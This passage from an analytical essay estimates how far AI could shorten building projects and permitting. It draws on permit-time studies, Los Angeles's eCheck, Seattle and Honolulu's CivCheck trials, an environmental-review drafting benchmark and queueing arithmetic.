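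Demirer and colleagues model steps that a firm assigns to its own workers or to AI, so a permit is an addition to their theory. A permit splits the chain and adds about an hour of checking for the developer, which is trivial next to the wait. Mistakes matter more, because an error in a permit application adds another review cycle, while a failed attempt inside a chain wastes only an hour. If each of three steps succeeds 95% of the time, all three succeed 86% of the time, so a firm that submits unchecked applications needs 1.17 cycles on average. With 60 days between reviews, Florida's upper figure, the extra 0.17 of a cycle adds ten days of delay, while skipping the check saves only about an hour. The delay may be shorter, since the city's corrections should make the second attempt better than the first. Even so, an AI-driven firm has good reason to have a careful reviewer, human or AI, check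 each application just before it is submitted.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats human verification as the last weak link, which would limit growth even if AI did 99% of the execution. A company can decide to trust its AI and check less, but a developer can't reduce the checking a permit requires, because the law assigns it to someone else.

Demirer and colleagues tested their theory by combining lists of the tasks in US occupations with data on how people use Anthropic's models. Steps done by AI tended to be adjacent. Among occupations with the same share of steps suited to AI, AI did fewer of those steps where they were scattered through the workflow. A GPT model supplied the order of the steps, and the results are correlations across occupations, so they are only indirect evidence about firms. They suggest that construction is a hard case for AI, because the Sacramento process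 breaks a developer's office work into about five pieces, while a simple insurance claim might be a single chain of steps.

### From the whole economy to one firm

Jones and Tonetti's model describes an industry or an economy, and the other two describe a single production process. None of them describes two firms competing. They imply a limit on the total gain from AI, but one firm's lead over another can be larger or smaller than that limit.

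The table of office and site work shows how a firm's lead can be larger. Suppose two firms share the city's 20 units of each task equally, so each produces five units of output. If one becomes AI-driven and gets unlimited office work, its output rises to ten, which gives it two-thirds of the market. It now gets twice as much from each crew as its rival does, so it can offer higher wages. If it hires away six of its rival's ten units of site work, it produces 16. The rival has four units of site work left, cuts its office work to match, and produces two. The city's output is then 18, still below the cap of 20, but the AI-driven firm produces 89% of it.

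This example greatly exaggerates the advantage because it gives office work the same weight as site work. With office work at 4.8% of costs, the firm would get only 2% to 5% more from each crew. The effect of that edge depends on how readily buyers switch between firms, an elasticity separate from the one between tasks. Suppose two developers have equal sales and one cuts its prices by 4%. If the elasticity between their flats is 5, the cheaper firm ends up with 55% of their combined sales. If it is 50, because buyers see the flats as nearly identical, the firm gets almost 90%, provided it can build that many. Flats differ in location and size, so the lower value seems more realistic.

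Jones expects scarce links to earn high returns, so the firm's lead can also be smaller than the total gain. If several AI-driven developers bid for the same few sites, most of their savings go to the landowners. A conventional developer that already holds approved sites owns part of the weak link, so its land becomes more valuable as its rivals' office work gets cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti's formula includes quantities but not waiting times, so in their model a permit office limits output only through the number of applications it can approve each year. A long wait doesn't limit that number if the office can work on any number of applications at once. But an office that approves only 100 buildings a year caps the whole city's output, however quickly it decides.

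### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree more about the facts that go into the arithmetic than about the arithmetic itself. One of those facts is the share of the critical path that is office work. If it were three-fifths, instant office work would make the whole project 2.5 times as fast, compared with 1.25 times in the earlier example, where the share was one-fifth. The share surely differs between an apartment building, a new drug and a mobile app, so one industry's figure can't settle the question for another.

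They also disagree about whether the slow steps will stay slow. Amodei and Coey expect effort to shift toward reducing the delays, while in Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, automating the remaining human tasks takes many decades. Which firms benefit depends on how the steps get faster. If a city speeds up every review, conventional firms save as many months as AI-driven ones, but if well-prepared applications pass in fewer review cycles, the saving goes to the firms that submit them.

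It is also unclear whether savings in the office improve a firm's results. Staff may spend the time they save checking the AI's output, as programmers do when they review its code, or a landowner may capture the savings by charging more for land. This is hard to test because the theories of bundles and chains both allow for small gains at first and a sudden jump later. Disappointing results at firms that have added a few AI tools are therefore weak evidence about firms that have rebuilt all their office work around AI.

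Finally, they disagree about how long a lead would last once competitors can use the same AI. If automation is profitable only when a firm automates many tasks at once, a conventional firm can't catch up by buying a single tool. But a start-up has no old organisation to change, so it could automate all those tasks from its first day.

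## How much of a building project's time AI can remove

Measured building times can narrow one of these disagreements, over how much of a building's critical path is office work. In *Where Is Housing Slow to Build, And Is It Getting Slower?* (2026), D'Amico, Soltas and Wang collected permit records from 60 US cities for 2000 to 2025. For each project they noted when the developer applied, when the city issued the permit and when the building was complete. The records cover more than a million permits, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow to Permit, Slow to Build*.

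D'Amico and colleagues estimated times for the same two projects in every city, a single-family house and a 20-unit apartment building, because a simple average would make a city that builds towers look slower than one that builds bungalows. They also corrected for projects still under way. The large buildings started in 2024 that are already complete are mostly the quick ones, so an average of only completed buildings would make recent years look too fast.

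The 20-unit building takes about 4.6 years in coastal cities such as Los Angeles, New York and San Francisco, but two years in Sunbelt cities such as Raleigh, Orlando and Phoenix. Permits account for 30% to 43% of the difference between the slowest and fastest cities. If that range holds for this 2.6-year gap, developers in the slow cities wait 9 to 13 months longer for the permit and then take 18 to 22 months longer to build. Most of the gap would therefore come after the city has approved the plans, when the developer has little design work left.

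Build times for houses vary similarly. Pro Builder's *Build Times Reach Nearly 4 Years in These Cities* (2026) reports that a standard single-family home takes almost four years where permitting is demanding. According to Chicago Booth Review, a builder in Indianapolis could build a house in less than half the time a comparable house in San Francisco waits for its permit.

Permit times roughly doubled between 2000 and 2023. They have shortened somewhat since then but are still much longer than in 2000. The standard apartment building had a 71% chance of approval within six months in 2000 and a 44% chance in 2025. Design software improved a great deal over those 25 years, but that evidently didn't prevent the longer waits.

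The delays seem to be expensive. An extra year of apartment permitting is correlated with 39% higher rents, though attractive cities may have both high rents and strict rules for other reasons. Gruber and Soltas (2026) calculate that permitting can explain a third of the gap between home prices and construction costs in Los Angeles.

The main limitation of these figures for judging AI is that they count time only from when the developer submits the permit application. By then the developer has found the site, raised the money and prepared the first full set of drawings, which together make up much of the project's office work. In a city like Sacramento, where planning approval comes before the building permit, the figures may also leave out the wait for that approval.

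### A worked example

The example below uses the two total times, 24 months in a fast city and 55 in a slow one. It assumes that the permit takes four months in the fast city and 15 in the slow one. The 11-month difference is 35% of the gap in total time, within the range that D'Amico and colleagues found. The example also assumes no separate planning approval and six months of office work before the application, all of it on the critical path.

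| | Fast city | Slow city |
|---|---|---|
| Office work before the application | 6 months | 6 months |
| Permit | 4 months | 15 months |
| Construction | 20 months | 40 months |
| Whole project | 30 months | 61 months |
| Early office work vanishes | 24 months (speed-up 1.25) | 55 months (1.11) |
| Early office work vanishes and permit time halves | 22 months (1.36) | 47.5 months (1.28) |
| Construction alone falls by a fifth | 26 months (1.15) | 53 months (1.15) |
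| All three savings together | 18 months (1.67) | 39.5 months (1.54) |

In the slow city, a builder who cut construction time by a fifth would save eight months, while a developer who did all the early office work instantly would save six. In the fast city, the developer would save more time than the builder. AI that speeds up only office work therefore saves the smallest share of a project's time in places like Los Angeles and San Francisco, where building is slowest.

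The speed-ups compare each project with its own earlier duration, so they overstate the lead over a rival. If the slow city halved its permit times for everyone, a conventional developer would also save 7.5 months and finish in 53.5 months. The AI-driven firm would finish in 47.5 months, 1.13 times as fast, and its lead would still be the six months it saved in its own office.

Applicants account for some of the permit time, because they have to answer each round of corrections. If the developer had the plans for five of the slow city's 15 months, an AI-driven firm that replied at once would finish the project in 50 months instead of 55. Combined with the time saved on early office work, that gives a speed-up of 1.22, all from work the firm does itself.

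The construction times are rougher estimates than the totals. The National Association of Home Builders' *Shorter Apartment Construction Time in 2025* (2026) uses a US Census Bureau survey in which buildings of 20 or more units took an average of 21.7 months from permit to completion. That is close to the fast city's 20 months. The slow city's 40 months is nearly twice the survey's average of 20.6 months for multifamily buildings across the West. But D'Amico and colleagues point out that the survey counts only completed projects and doesn't adjust for the kinds of projects they are, and the West includes Phoenix as well as Los Angeles. Removing the early office work would give a speed-up of 1.11 however the 55 months were divided between permit and construction.

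The speed-up depends heavily on the assumption that early office work takes six months. If it took 12 months, removing it would make the project 1.5 times as fast in the fast city and 1.22 times as fast in the slow one. Six months may be too short. Cunningham and Orlando (2024) timed US apartment and condominium projects from the first announcement and found that planning and permitting together took three to four months longer than construction. On that basis, the fast city's project would spend about 20 months in planning before the developer applied for the permit. If all of that were office work, removing it would make the whole project about 1.8 times as fast.

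That is an upper limit, because planning also includes zoning hearings, talks with lenders and waiting for a better market. But developers clearly account for some of the planning time themselves. Jannene reported in Urban Milwaukee that the approval times in a study of the Milwaukee area include periods when developers are raising money or completing construction plans after the zoning decision. Once the researchers removed those periods, the suburb of Wauwatosa appeared to be the fastest of the places compared. An AI-driven developer could complete the plans much sooner, but it would still have to persuade a bank to lend.

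Shorter projects can also increase the number of buildings finished each year. If a developer can fund only ten buildings at a time, cutting each from 61 months to 47.5 raises its output from about 2 buildings a year to 2.5. *Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply* (Gabriel and Kung, 2024) uses data on multifamily projects permitted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2022 to estimate the effect across the whole city. It finds that making approvals 25% shorter and less uncertain would increase the rate of housing production by at least 11.9%, simply because projects already started would finish earlier. That gain would go to every developer in the city.

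### The Los Angeles fire rebuild

In January 2025, fires destroyed nearly 13,000 homes in and around Los Angeles, mainly in Pacific Palisades and Altadena. Officials responded with an AI plan checker, among many other measures, so the rebuild is a practical test of how much sooner houses get built when plans are checked faster.

The tool, eCheck, from the Sydney company Archistar, does pre-screening, an automated check of an application before the owner formally submits it. LA County's workshop slides, *Rebuilding Together* (2026), describe the steps. An owner looks up the property, answers a few questions and uploads the drawings as a PDF. The software measures the drawings, compares them with the rules clause by clause and produces a report that the owner attaches to the permit application. For a like-for-like rebuild, which has to stay close to the size of the lost house, it checks whether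 the height or footprint exceeds the old one by more than 10%. It can also check room sizes, windows, stairs, smoke alarms and some special rules for high-fire-hazard areas.

At the time of the January 2026 workshop, eCheck could not check structural plans and calculations, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans. Human reviewers checked those, and they also reviewed applications that came with an eCheck report. If officials review the structure and the room sizes at the same time, an instant check of room sizes might not speed up the permit at all. The main benefit would be catching mistakes that would otherwise lead to another review cycle.

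Archistar, which sells the system, gives far more optimistic figures. It says the system reduces three or more technical reviews to one and cuts permit time from 12 months to one or two, or to zero in cities that allow automatic approval. These are general claims about the product, and the Los Angeles results can't confirm them.

*After devastating fires, L.A. made one part of rebuilding easy* reports that, according to state officials, local governments issued permits for houses and secondary homes three times as fast in 2025 as in the five years before the fires (Christopher, 2026). By the fires' first anniversary, owners had permits for more than 2,600 homes, about a fifth of those lost, and officials were reviewing another 3,340.

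But eCheck arrived alongside several changes that would have sped up permits without it. The state waived some building-code requirements. The governor and the mayor ordered faster permits for like-for-like rebuilds, and the county tried letting professionals certify simple plans themselves. The city suspended fees, set a 30-day target for first reviews and brought staff from ten departments into one permit centre. An Altadena architect, Tim Vordtriede, told Christopher that planning approvals that normally took three months were taking three days.

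An earlier disaster also shows that quick permits don't require such a tool. One year after fires near Boulder, Colorado, in late 2021, owners had permits for 30% of the destroyed homes, a larger share than in Los Angeles. The comparison is loose, because towns differ in wealth, terrain and insurance. Isolating eCheck's effect would require comparing similar applications with and without its reports under the same rules. According to Crosstown's *Palisades post-fire rebuilding efforts start to sputter* (2026), it was unclear how much the mayor's measures, including eCheck, had reduced the delays.

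Some of the other measures also offer the savings an AI-driven firm hopes for, without using AI. Two architects created the Foothill Catalog, a set of house designs that the county approves in advance. An owner who picks one skips most of the design work and part of the review. One of the founders says this saves at least 10% of the development cost of a custom house, though that is again a seller's estimate. Any conventional builder can use such a plan. Self-certification might even favour conventional firms, since it relies on a licensed architect or engineer to vouch for the plans, and a firm that doesn't have one would need to hire one.

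### Days with officials and days with applicants

A permit can be late because officials are slow to read the plans or because the applicant is slow to correct them. Los Angeles County's dashboard for the fire rebuild counts business days in county review separately from business days spent waiting for the applicant to resubmit (*2025 LAC Unincorporated Area*).

Handling a permit application faster might save little of the total time needed for a house. In early January 2026, the average wait between application and permit was 49 days across all types of permit related to the Palisades rebuild, according to the city's building department. New houses in the Pacific states took an average of 10.3 months from permit to completion in 2025 (NAHB, 2026). The two periods add up to about 362 days. If the applicant had the plans for 20 of the 49 days, a firm that corrected them instantly would finish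 less than 6% sooner. Even an instant permit would make the whole project only 1.16 times as fast. The 49-day average includes simple electrical permits, so the wait for a whole new house was probably longer, and a fast applicant could save more.

Owners also waited for officials outside plan review. David Shirley, a builder who lost his own home, told Crosstown that one house had needed 16 clearances. David Waite, a land-use lawyer, said the main obstacle to permits was getting approvals from more than a dozen departments, including the water and power utility. The county's dashboard has a separate stage for plans that have passed the building check but still lack these clearances. A pre-screening tool can't shorten that stage unless the other departments accept its results.

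Permits fell from 495 in October 2025 to 373 in December, but applications fell too, and both usually decline at the end of the year. Some owners weren't ready to build. Devang Shah of Genesis Builders, which sells fixed-price rebuilds in Altadena, said people had taken out permits and then abandoned their plans because they hadn't worked out the costs. Others were still fighting with insurers, utilities and banks.

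Across Los Angeles County, owners had permits for 26.7% of the destroyed structures by early 2026 but had completed only 0.47% (Alin, 2026, *Wildfire Recovery Accelerating in LA County, New Report Shows*). By July, 18 months after the fire, the Palisades had more than 1,400 rebuilding permits and 28 properties cleared for occupancy (Seedorff, 2026, *18 months later*). Malibu announced its first completed rebuild and its 100th permit in mid-September (*Malibu Announces Two Milestones In Rebuilding Effort From Palisades Fire*, 2026). Abel (2026), in *City appears to jump the gun on 100-permit milestone*, questioned the permit count and found that Malibu was behind the pace of its rebuild after the Woolsey fire of 2018.

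Few houses are finished partly because construction takes time. A house permitted in October 2025, the peak month, would ordinarily be finished around August 2026. Faster permits let construction start sooner, but the owner still waits most of a year for the house.

A fast check doesn't always settle a disagreement. *Palisades Fire family says City of LA is delaying rebuild* (Seedorff, 2026) describes a family who said in August 2026 that they were ready to build but couldn't because of a dispute with the city over a 5-foot setback, the required distance between a building and the lot boundary. eCheck can measure a setback and warn the owner that it is too small, but someone with authority still has to decide whether to allow it.

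Improving approvals may not be enough for apartments either. In Santa Monica, projects still took more than six years despite the city's reforms, according to a RAND study reported by Hall (2026) in *Santa Monica Housing Approvals Reformed, But Construction Still Slow*. Some of those projects presumably began under the old rules, so the reforms' full effect may take years to appear.

### Deliveries, construction and inspections

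Once a developer has the permit, AI can save time mainly by helping people and materials arrive when the project needs them. The length of each step is the most time AI could save on it, not a measurement of what AI has saved, and a real system would save less.

AI could most obviously shorten the gap between permit and groundbreaking. According to NAHB, multifamily buildings completed in 2025 took 18.9 months from permit to completion and 16.5 months from the start of construction, a gap of 2.4 months. Developers use that time to close loans, sign contractors and order materials. If an AI-driven firm had all of this ready on the day the permit arrived, it would get from permit to completion 1.15 times as fast. Some firms may wait for other reasons, such as a crew that is still busy elsewhere.

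Better purchasing can save more time than it takes to place an order, as the missing deliveries at DuPont showed in the 1950s. Electrical hookups are a modern example. LAist, a Los Angeles news site, reported a study in which underground hookups for new buildings took more than eight months on average. A developer who requests the connection a year before the building is complete may lose no time, while one who requests it two months before could have a finished building sit empty for half a year. AI that tracks every such deadline could prevent that delay without making the utility faster, but a competent project manager could too. If every developer applied earlier, the queue might just get longer.

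Construction itself probably takes a good deal longer than it has to. Buildings of 20 or more units took 16.2 months from permit to completion in 2015 and 21.7 months in 2025. Returning to the 2015 pace would cut the time by a quarter, so the one-fifth reduction in the worked example is physically plausible. Construction also takes about twice as long in Los Angeles as in Phoenix, and the time concrete needs to cure doesn't explain the difference.

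It is much less certain how much of this slack AI scheduling could recover. A scheduling system can send electricians to the right site on the right morning, but it can't increase the number of electricians, and NAHB says that builders still face a shortage of skilled labour. Larger buildings also take longer, and the share of multifamily buildings with 50 or more units rose from 43% in 2009 to 57% in 2025. D'Amico and colleagues cite research on how far developers adjust the length of construction to demand. A developer that slows down because flats are selling badly wouldn't benefit from a faster schedule.

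Amdahl's law again limits the gain from robots on building sites if each handles only one trade. NAHB's *Which Stage of Construction Takes the Most Time* (2026) reports that interior finishes, such as drywall, painting, cabinets and flooring, take an average of 6.4 weeks, longer than any other major stage of a single-family house. The average house takes 8.8 months (about 38 weeks) from permit to completion. A robot crew that did the finishes twice as fast would save 3.2 weeks, making the whole project 1.09 times as fast. Doing them instantly would make it 1.2 times as fast, the most that speeding up any single stage could achieve. To halve the total time, robots would have to take over several stages and the handovers between them.

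Remote inspections, in which an official checks the work by video, could save the time crews spend waiting for a visit. Los Angeles County's dashboard lists five inspection stages for a new house. If work stopped for two days before each one, same-day video inspections would save ten working days, or about 5% of a 38-week project. The two-day wait is an assumption, and the saving would be smaller if crews had other work to do on the site. The city would also have to offer video inspections, and conventional builders could book them just as easily.

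## Whether AI shortens permitting and government review

Los Angeles changed too many things at once for anyone to tell how much eCheck sped up its permits. Seattle and Honolulu have published figures for a similar pre-screening tool, CivCheck. Seattle tested it on real applications without changing how the city issued permits. Honolulu put it into service and has required it for most work on houses since September 2026. US federal agencies are also trying AI, mainly to draft environmental reviews and sort public comments.

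### Seattle's test

Seattle reviews construction applications in two stages. In intake screening, staff check that the application is complete. In plan review, several teams check that the design complies with the zoning and building codes. For small homes such as townhouses and backyard cottages, the median application goes through 2.6 review cycles at intake and 3.7 in plan review, and each cycle takes about a month.

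CivCheck uses AI to read the plans and forms, then checks what it has read against fixed rules, such as the maximum share of a lot that a house may cover. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes a trial that ran from March to October 2025. CivCheck's employees, rather than applicants, loaded the applications into the tool, and city staff compared the results with their own reviews.

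The city tested CivCheck's intake screening on 29 applications that staff had recently screened by hand. Reviewers had recorded 90 reasons for sending them back, 35 of which concerned things CivCheck wasn't set up to check. It caught 48 of the other 55 (87%), or 53% of all 90. CivCheck also flagged four missing land surveys that staff had decided not to require. One of those sites had steep slopes, which normally make a survey mandatory, but all the work was inside an existing basement.

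In plan review, CivCheck made 1,262 checks on 57 applications and agreed with the city's reviewers 91.7% of the time. It flagged something the reviewer approved in 1.9% of checks. It passed something the reviewer wanted corrected in 6.4%, or about 81 missed corrections, an average of 1.4 per application.

The city then modelled how much time applicants might save.

| | Without pre-screening | With the checks in the trial | With broader checks |
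|---|---|---|---|
| Median days at intake | 54.5 | 29 | 8 |
| Average review cycles at intake | 2.55 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Median days in plan review | 161 | 146 | 117 |
| Median review cycles in plan review | 3.72 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

The first column shows what happened. The other two are projections that assume applicants fix every error CivCheck finds before they submit. The eight-day figure also assumes that CivCheck could do every intake check and miss no errors, although it missed seven of the 55 errors it was set up to catch.

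The projections for plan review depend even less on the trial. The city took records of similar projects permitted in the year to October 2025 and assumed that pre-screening had removed either two individual reviews or one whole cycle. The 91.7% agreement makes that assumption more believable, but the city didn't use that figure in its calculation.

Even if the projections are right, the whole process of getting a new house would speed up by less. The two medians add up to roughly 216 days for both stages, which would fall to 175 days with the trial's checks or 125 with the broader ones. A new house in the Pacific states takes about 313 days from permit to completion, so the process from application to finished house would be 1.08 or 1.21 times as fast.

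### Why a cycle lasts as long as its slowest review

On average, six teams work on each plan review at the same time, and the applicant can't move on until the last one finishes. If the zoning team takes 15 days, the structural team 25 and the drainage team 30, making the first two reviews instant would save the applicant no time, because the drainage review would still take 30 days.

Seattle's model shows the same effect. Removing one zoning review and one structural review from each project cut plan review by only 15 days, while removing one review cycle for every team cut it by 44 days. Some of the slower reviews may be hard to automate. Structural reviewers were more sceptical than their colleagues that AI could assess complex engineering, and some staff thought reviews of this kind caused the longest delays.

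A pre-screening tool removes a whole cycle only if it finds every error that would send the application back. The city concluded in a shorter account, *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?*, that the range of things a tool can check matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose an application has three errors and the tool has the same independent chance of catching each. If that chance is 87%, the tool catches all three 66% of the time (0.87³). At 53%, CivCheck's rate across all the reasons intake staff recorded, that falls to 15%. These percentages are rough, since a careless applicant makes several errors at once and real errors therefore probably cluster.

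The errors that CivCheck caught in plan review were often simple, such as missing smoke alarms or a house that covered too much of its lot. An AI-driven developer could find these with its own software before submitting, whether or not the city offered a tool. The developer could also use the software to attempt judgments that can't be reduced to fixed rules, such as whether a basement job needs a survey of the slope outside. But the reviewer would still make the final decision, and Seattle acknowledges that some of its requirements are ambiguous.

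The city recommended another trial, in which the tool would be optional for applicants and would only check for completeness. Several of the 20 builders, architects and other applicants the city interviewed worried that a poor tool would just add another hurdle.

### Honolulu's permits

In August 2025, Honolulu replaced the permit system it had used since 1998 with HNL Build, a website for filing and tracking applications. Leonard (2026), in *Honolulu Building Permits Moving Faster For Homes, Slower For Businesses*, reported that the median wait for a new building permit was 2.5 months between August and April, down from four months a year earlier. But the median for commercial buildings rose from 85 days to about four months. The permitting department told Honolulu Civil Beat that commercial projects were more complex and that it had trouble filling posts for engineers and electricians.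 A fifth of its positions were vacant.

Leonard also found that only 30% of people who applied under the new system had a permit within eight months, up from 20% before. The median wait for all applicants must therefore be longer than eight months, not 2.5. The 2.5-month figure presumably covers only permits that the city has already issued, which leaves out the slowest cases. The rise from 20% to 30% is probably the better sign of improvement, though it is much less impressive.

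The city also changed which steps its official clock counts. Its staff used to spend months checking each application for basic requirements before the formal review. Some applicants now do this check themselves in CivCheck, and the clock starts only when they have finished.

CivCheck opened to the public in December 2025. Early figures from the Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting show 32.5 days for about two dozen projects that used CivCheck, compared with 70 days for projects that didn't. The department's *DPP Launches Priority Review to fast-track permits using CivCheck* compares residential permits more fully.

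| | Without CivCheck | With CivCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Permits compared | 17 | 19 |
| Average days to a decision | 73 | 32.5 |
| Average review cycles | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Average corrections | 23.5 | 7.7 |

Each cycle took about as long with CivCheck (23 days) as without it (21 days), so practically all of the saving came from having two fewer cycles. This is how Seattle expected pre-screening to work.

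It is much less clear that CivCheck caused the difference. Applicants chose whether to use it, and those who did may already have been better at drawing plans, so they might have needed only 1.4 cycles without it. The comparison also leaves out the time applicants spent in CivCheck. An applicant who spent 40 days there to save 40 days of review would have finished no sooner.

The slowest CivCheck projects may be missing from the average too. According to the department's *City earns national AI 50 award for innovative permit review technology*, the figures come from Clariti, which owns CivCheck, and cover permits whose reviews were completed in the first quarter of 2026. An application filed on the day of the public launch could have waited at most 113 days by the end of that quarter, so any that took longer wouldn't be counted.

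The wider fall in waiting times is even harder to attribute, because Honolulu introduced HNL Build and CivCheck within four months of each other. The city had also made large gains without either. News From The States reported that building code reviews of residential plans, which had taken six months or more at worst, fell to an average of nine days after the department hired and trained staff and changed its procedures. Speeding up one stage can also move the queue to the next. Route Fifty's *How tech sped up Honolulu's housing permits* (2025) reports that after the city cut its initial check from about six months to days, a backlog built up at code review.

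CivCheck has been compulsory for most residential projects since 1 September 2026 (*DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1*), so new data should no longer be skewed by which applicants choose to use it. On 24 September, Caires (2026), in *Honolulu building permit backlog grows despite AI processing tools*, reported that the backlog was growing and that applications had risen by 34% since HNL Build's launch. The growing backlog is little evidence about the rule's effect, because the rule was only three weeks old and even the CivCheck permits in the department's comparison took more than a month on average.

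In October, Leonard's *While Honolulu Waits For Permits, These Cities Are Already Building* (2026) reported that developers in Reno or Indianapolis could finish a 20-unit apartment building while those in Honolulu were still waiting for a permit. That comparison uses data from D'Amico and colleagues that end in 2025, so it doesn't test the rule either. A proper test would measure the time from when an owner first opens CivCheck to when the permit arrives, and would include applications that are still pending.

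### Drafting environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires an environmental impact statement for many major US projects that need federal approval, including some pipelines, mines and power lines. The statement is a detailed study of how the project would affect its surroundings. These statements usually take about two years, according to *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint* (Soraghan, 2026).

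OpenAI and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, created a test of how well AI can draft these statements. *DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, describes 102 tasks taken from statements by 18 federal agencies and one Hawaii state agency. Nineteen experts wrote the instructions and scoring guides. In each task, an AI agent received the instructions and a list of source documents, found the relevant facts and wrote part of a statement.

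The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 3.75 out of 5 from a panel of AI judges, with 4.54 for clarity and 3.47 for accuracy. Experts gave it 4.1 on a sample of 25 tasks, but they saw only the draft that the AI judges had rated highest for each task. A score of 4 means a mostly correct draft with minor omissions. Such a draft would be useful to an expert, but an agency might have to defend the finished statement in court, and the scoring didn't fully measure whether the agency could do so.

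The agents took an average of 8 to 14 minutes per draft, but OpenAI (2026) reports that the experts thought AI could save only one to five hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15% of drafting time. If five hours is 15%, a subsection takes about 33 hours to draft, and about 28 of them remain after the AI delivers its draft. Much of that time presumably goes to checking facts and citations, where the experts found recurring mistakes.

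Today's AI would probably save more than 15%. The agents ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger models. More accurate drafts would need less checking, so the saving could grow quickly.

But drafting is only part of an environmental review. Agencies also have to commission studies, consult one another, choose which alternatives to examine and respond to the public. The benchmark left out most of this work because the agents received the relevant documents at the start. Suppose drafting takes up 30% of a two-year review, all of it on the critical path. Cutting drafting time by 15% would save about a month, a speed-up of 1.05. Even instant drafting would give a speed-up of only 1.43, and the review would take almost 17 months.

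### AI for the rest of the paperwork

AI may save more time on other administrative work. The benchmark is part of PermitAI, a set of tools that the laboratory is developing for federal agencies. One tool searches more than 140,000 documents, and in its presentation *PermitAI*, the laboratory estimates that it brings gains of about 50% in researching past reviews. Another, CommentNEPA, sorts more than 2,500 public comments an hour and cuts the time this takes by an average of 94%. These are the laboratory's own figures, mostly from trials with test users.

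The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *The Work Before the Work* gives a similar example from the engineering firm Jacobs. Sorting 2,600 comments on one federal project would normally take four people four weeks. With AI, it took four hours to prepare the data and another hour or two to run the system. The article argues that such paperwork causes most of the delay, rather than the environmental analysis. If so, AI could shorten a review by much more than the drafting estimate suggests.

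That holds only where the paperwork is what holds up the decision. If the agency is also waiting for a year-long wildlife survey, faster sorting saves money but doesn't bring the decision any sooner.

The federal government is now paying for more such tools. Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026) reports that three agencies will share about $14 million. The Army Corps of Engineers expects to save more than 42,000 staff hours a year. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration hopes to cut three to 60 days from its environmental assessments, which are shorter than full impact statements. Emily Domenech, who heads the council that awarded the money, said that people would still do the reviews and that some of the gains would come from changes as basic as replacing PDFs with online forms.

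For nuclear power, the laboratory's results cover the environmental paperwork. Six of the 102 drafting tasks came from statements by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the laboratory tried CommentNEPA on comments sent to the commission. A new reactor also needs a safety review. Neither result shows how much AI would shorten that review or how much sooner a developer would get its licence.

### Changed rules and lawsuits

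Some federal approvals have become much faster, mainly because the government changed the rules. Soraghan reports that once staff had finished the environmental documents, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission took an average of 178 days to approve a gas pipeline under President Biden and 102 days under President Trump, up to December 2025. AI drafting of those documents can't explain the difference, because the count began after they were complete.

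The change at the Interior Department appears to be much larger. Taylor Rogers, a White House spokesperson, said that environmental impact statements there now take at most 28 days. Going from two years to 28 days is about 26 times faster, far more than anyone expects from better drafting. This is partly because agencies often no longer ask for public comments and now run reviews at the same time instead of one after another. Alex Herrgott, a former federal permitting official, said that one project saved eight months because two agencies assessed its effect on salmon at the same time.

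The Supreme Court's May 2025 ruling in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* also reduced the work of environmental review. The court held that agencies have to study only the effects of the project itself, not those of later or related projects. The ruling made judges less likely to cancel an approval because of a flawed environmental impact statement.

Time saved in review may be lost if a project ends up in court. By December 2025, environmental groups had sued over the lack of public participation in reviews of nine mining, oil and gas projects. Ted Boling, a lawyer who worked on permitting in government for decades, argued that agencies that don't ask for comments may miss a problem that a judge later uses as a reason to block the project. A case that delayed construction by 18 months would cancel most of the gain from a 28-day review.

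A comparison of 2024 with 2026 will therefore mix the effect of federal AI tools with the effects of all these changes. Boling said the government hadn't released enough data to show whether permitting had become faster overall.

The changes help a conventional pipeline company as much as an AI-driven one. The same administration has tried to block wind projects, so a wind developer with much better documents than a pipeline company could still easily wait longer.

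### When applications outnumber reviewers

AI can also slow permitting by letting firms file more applications. Suppose a permit office has enough staff for 100 reviews a month and each application needs two, so the office can finish 50 applications a month. Developers initially file 45 a month. The table shows what happens over a year if AI lets them file a third more, if it also makes their applications cleaner, and if objections take up a fifth of the reviewers' time. All the figures are invented.

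| | Filed per month | Cycles each | Office can finish per month | Backlog after a year | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 45 | 2 | 50 | None | None |
| More applications | 60 | 2 | 50 | 120 | 2.4 months |
| More and cleaner applications | 60 | 1.6 | 62.5 | None | None |
| More objections | 45 | 2 | 40 | 60 | 1.5 months |
| More applications and more objections | 60 | 2 | 40 | 240 | 6 months |
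| All three changes | 60 | 1.6 | 50 | 120 | 2.4 months |

In the second row, ten more applications arrive each month than the office can finish. After a year, 120 are waiting, and the office needs 2.4 months to clear them. The delay keeps growing until developers file less or the office hires more reviewers. In the third row, cleaner applications solve the problem only because they cut the number of cycles by a fifth, just enough to offset the extra filings.

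Waits grow even before an office reaches its limit, because applications arrive unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and one application processed at a time, an application spends an average of 1/(m − n) months in the office, where m is the number of applications the office can finish each month and n is the number that arrive. If m is 50 and n is 45, the average is a fifth of a month, or about six days. If n rises 9%, to 49, the average becomes a month, five times as long.

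Honolulu's experience shows that more filings can undo a gain in efficiency. Honolulu Civil Beat found that the city processed over 17,000 permits in roughly the first eight months of HNL Build, compared with 12,000 a year earlier, but the backlog was growing by September. The extra applications may have had little to do with AI, since a new website alone could have made filing easier.

A longer queue can still benefit the firm that caused it. Suppose one AI-driven developer files all 15 of the extra applications in the second row. If the office works in order of arrival, the developer gets a quarter of the approvals, or 12.5 a month, and approvals for everyone else fall from 45 to 37.5. Each of the developer's projects takes longer than before, but its share of the city's new buildings rises. That may be worthwhile for a firm that competes on volume, provided it can find the sites and the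 money. The city could prevent this by limiting how many applications one firm may have in the queue, or by charging application fees high enough to pay for another reviewer.

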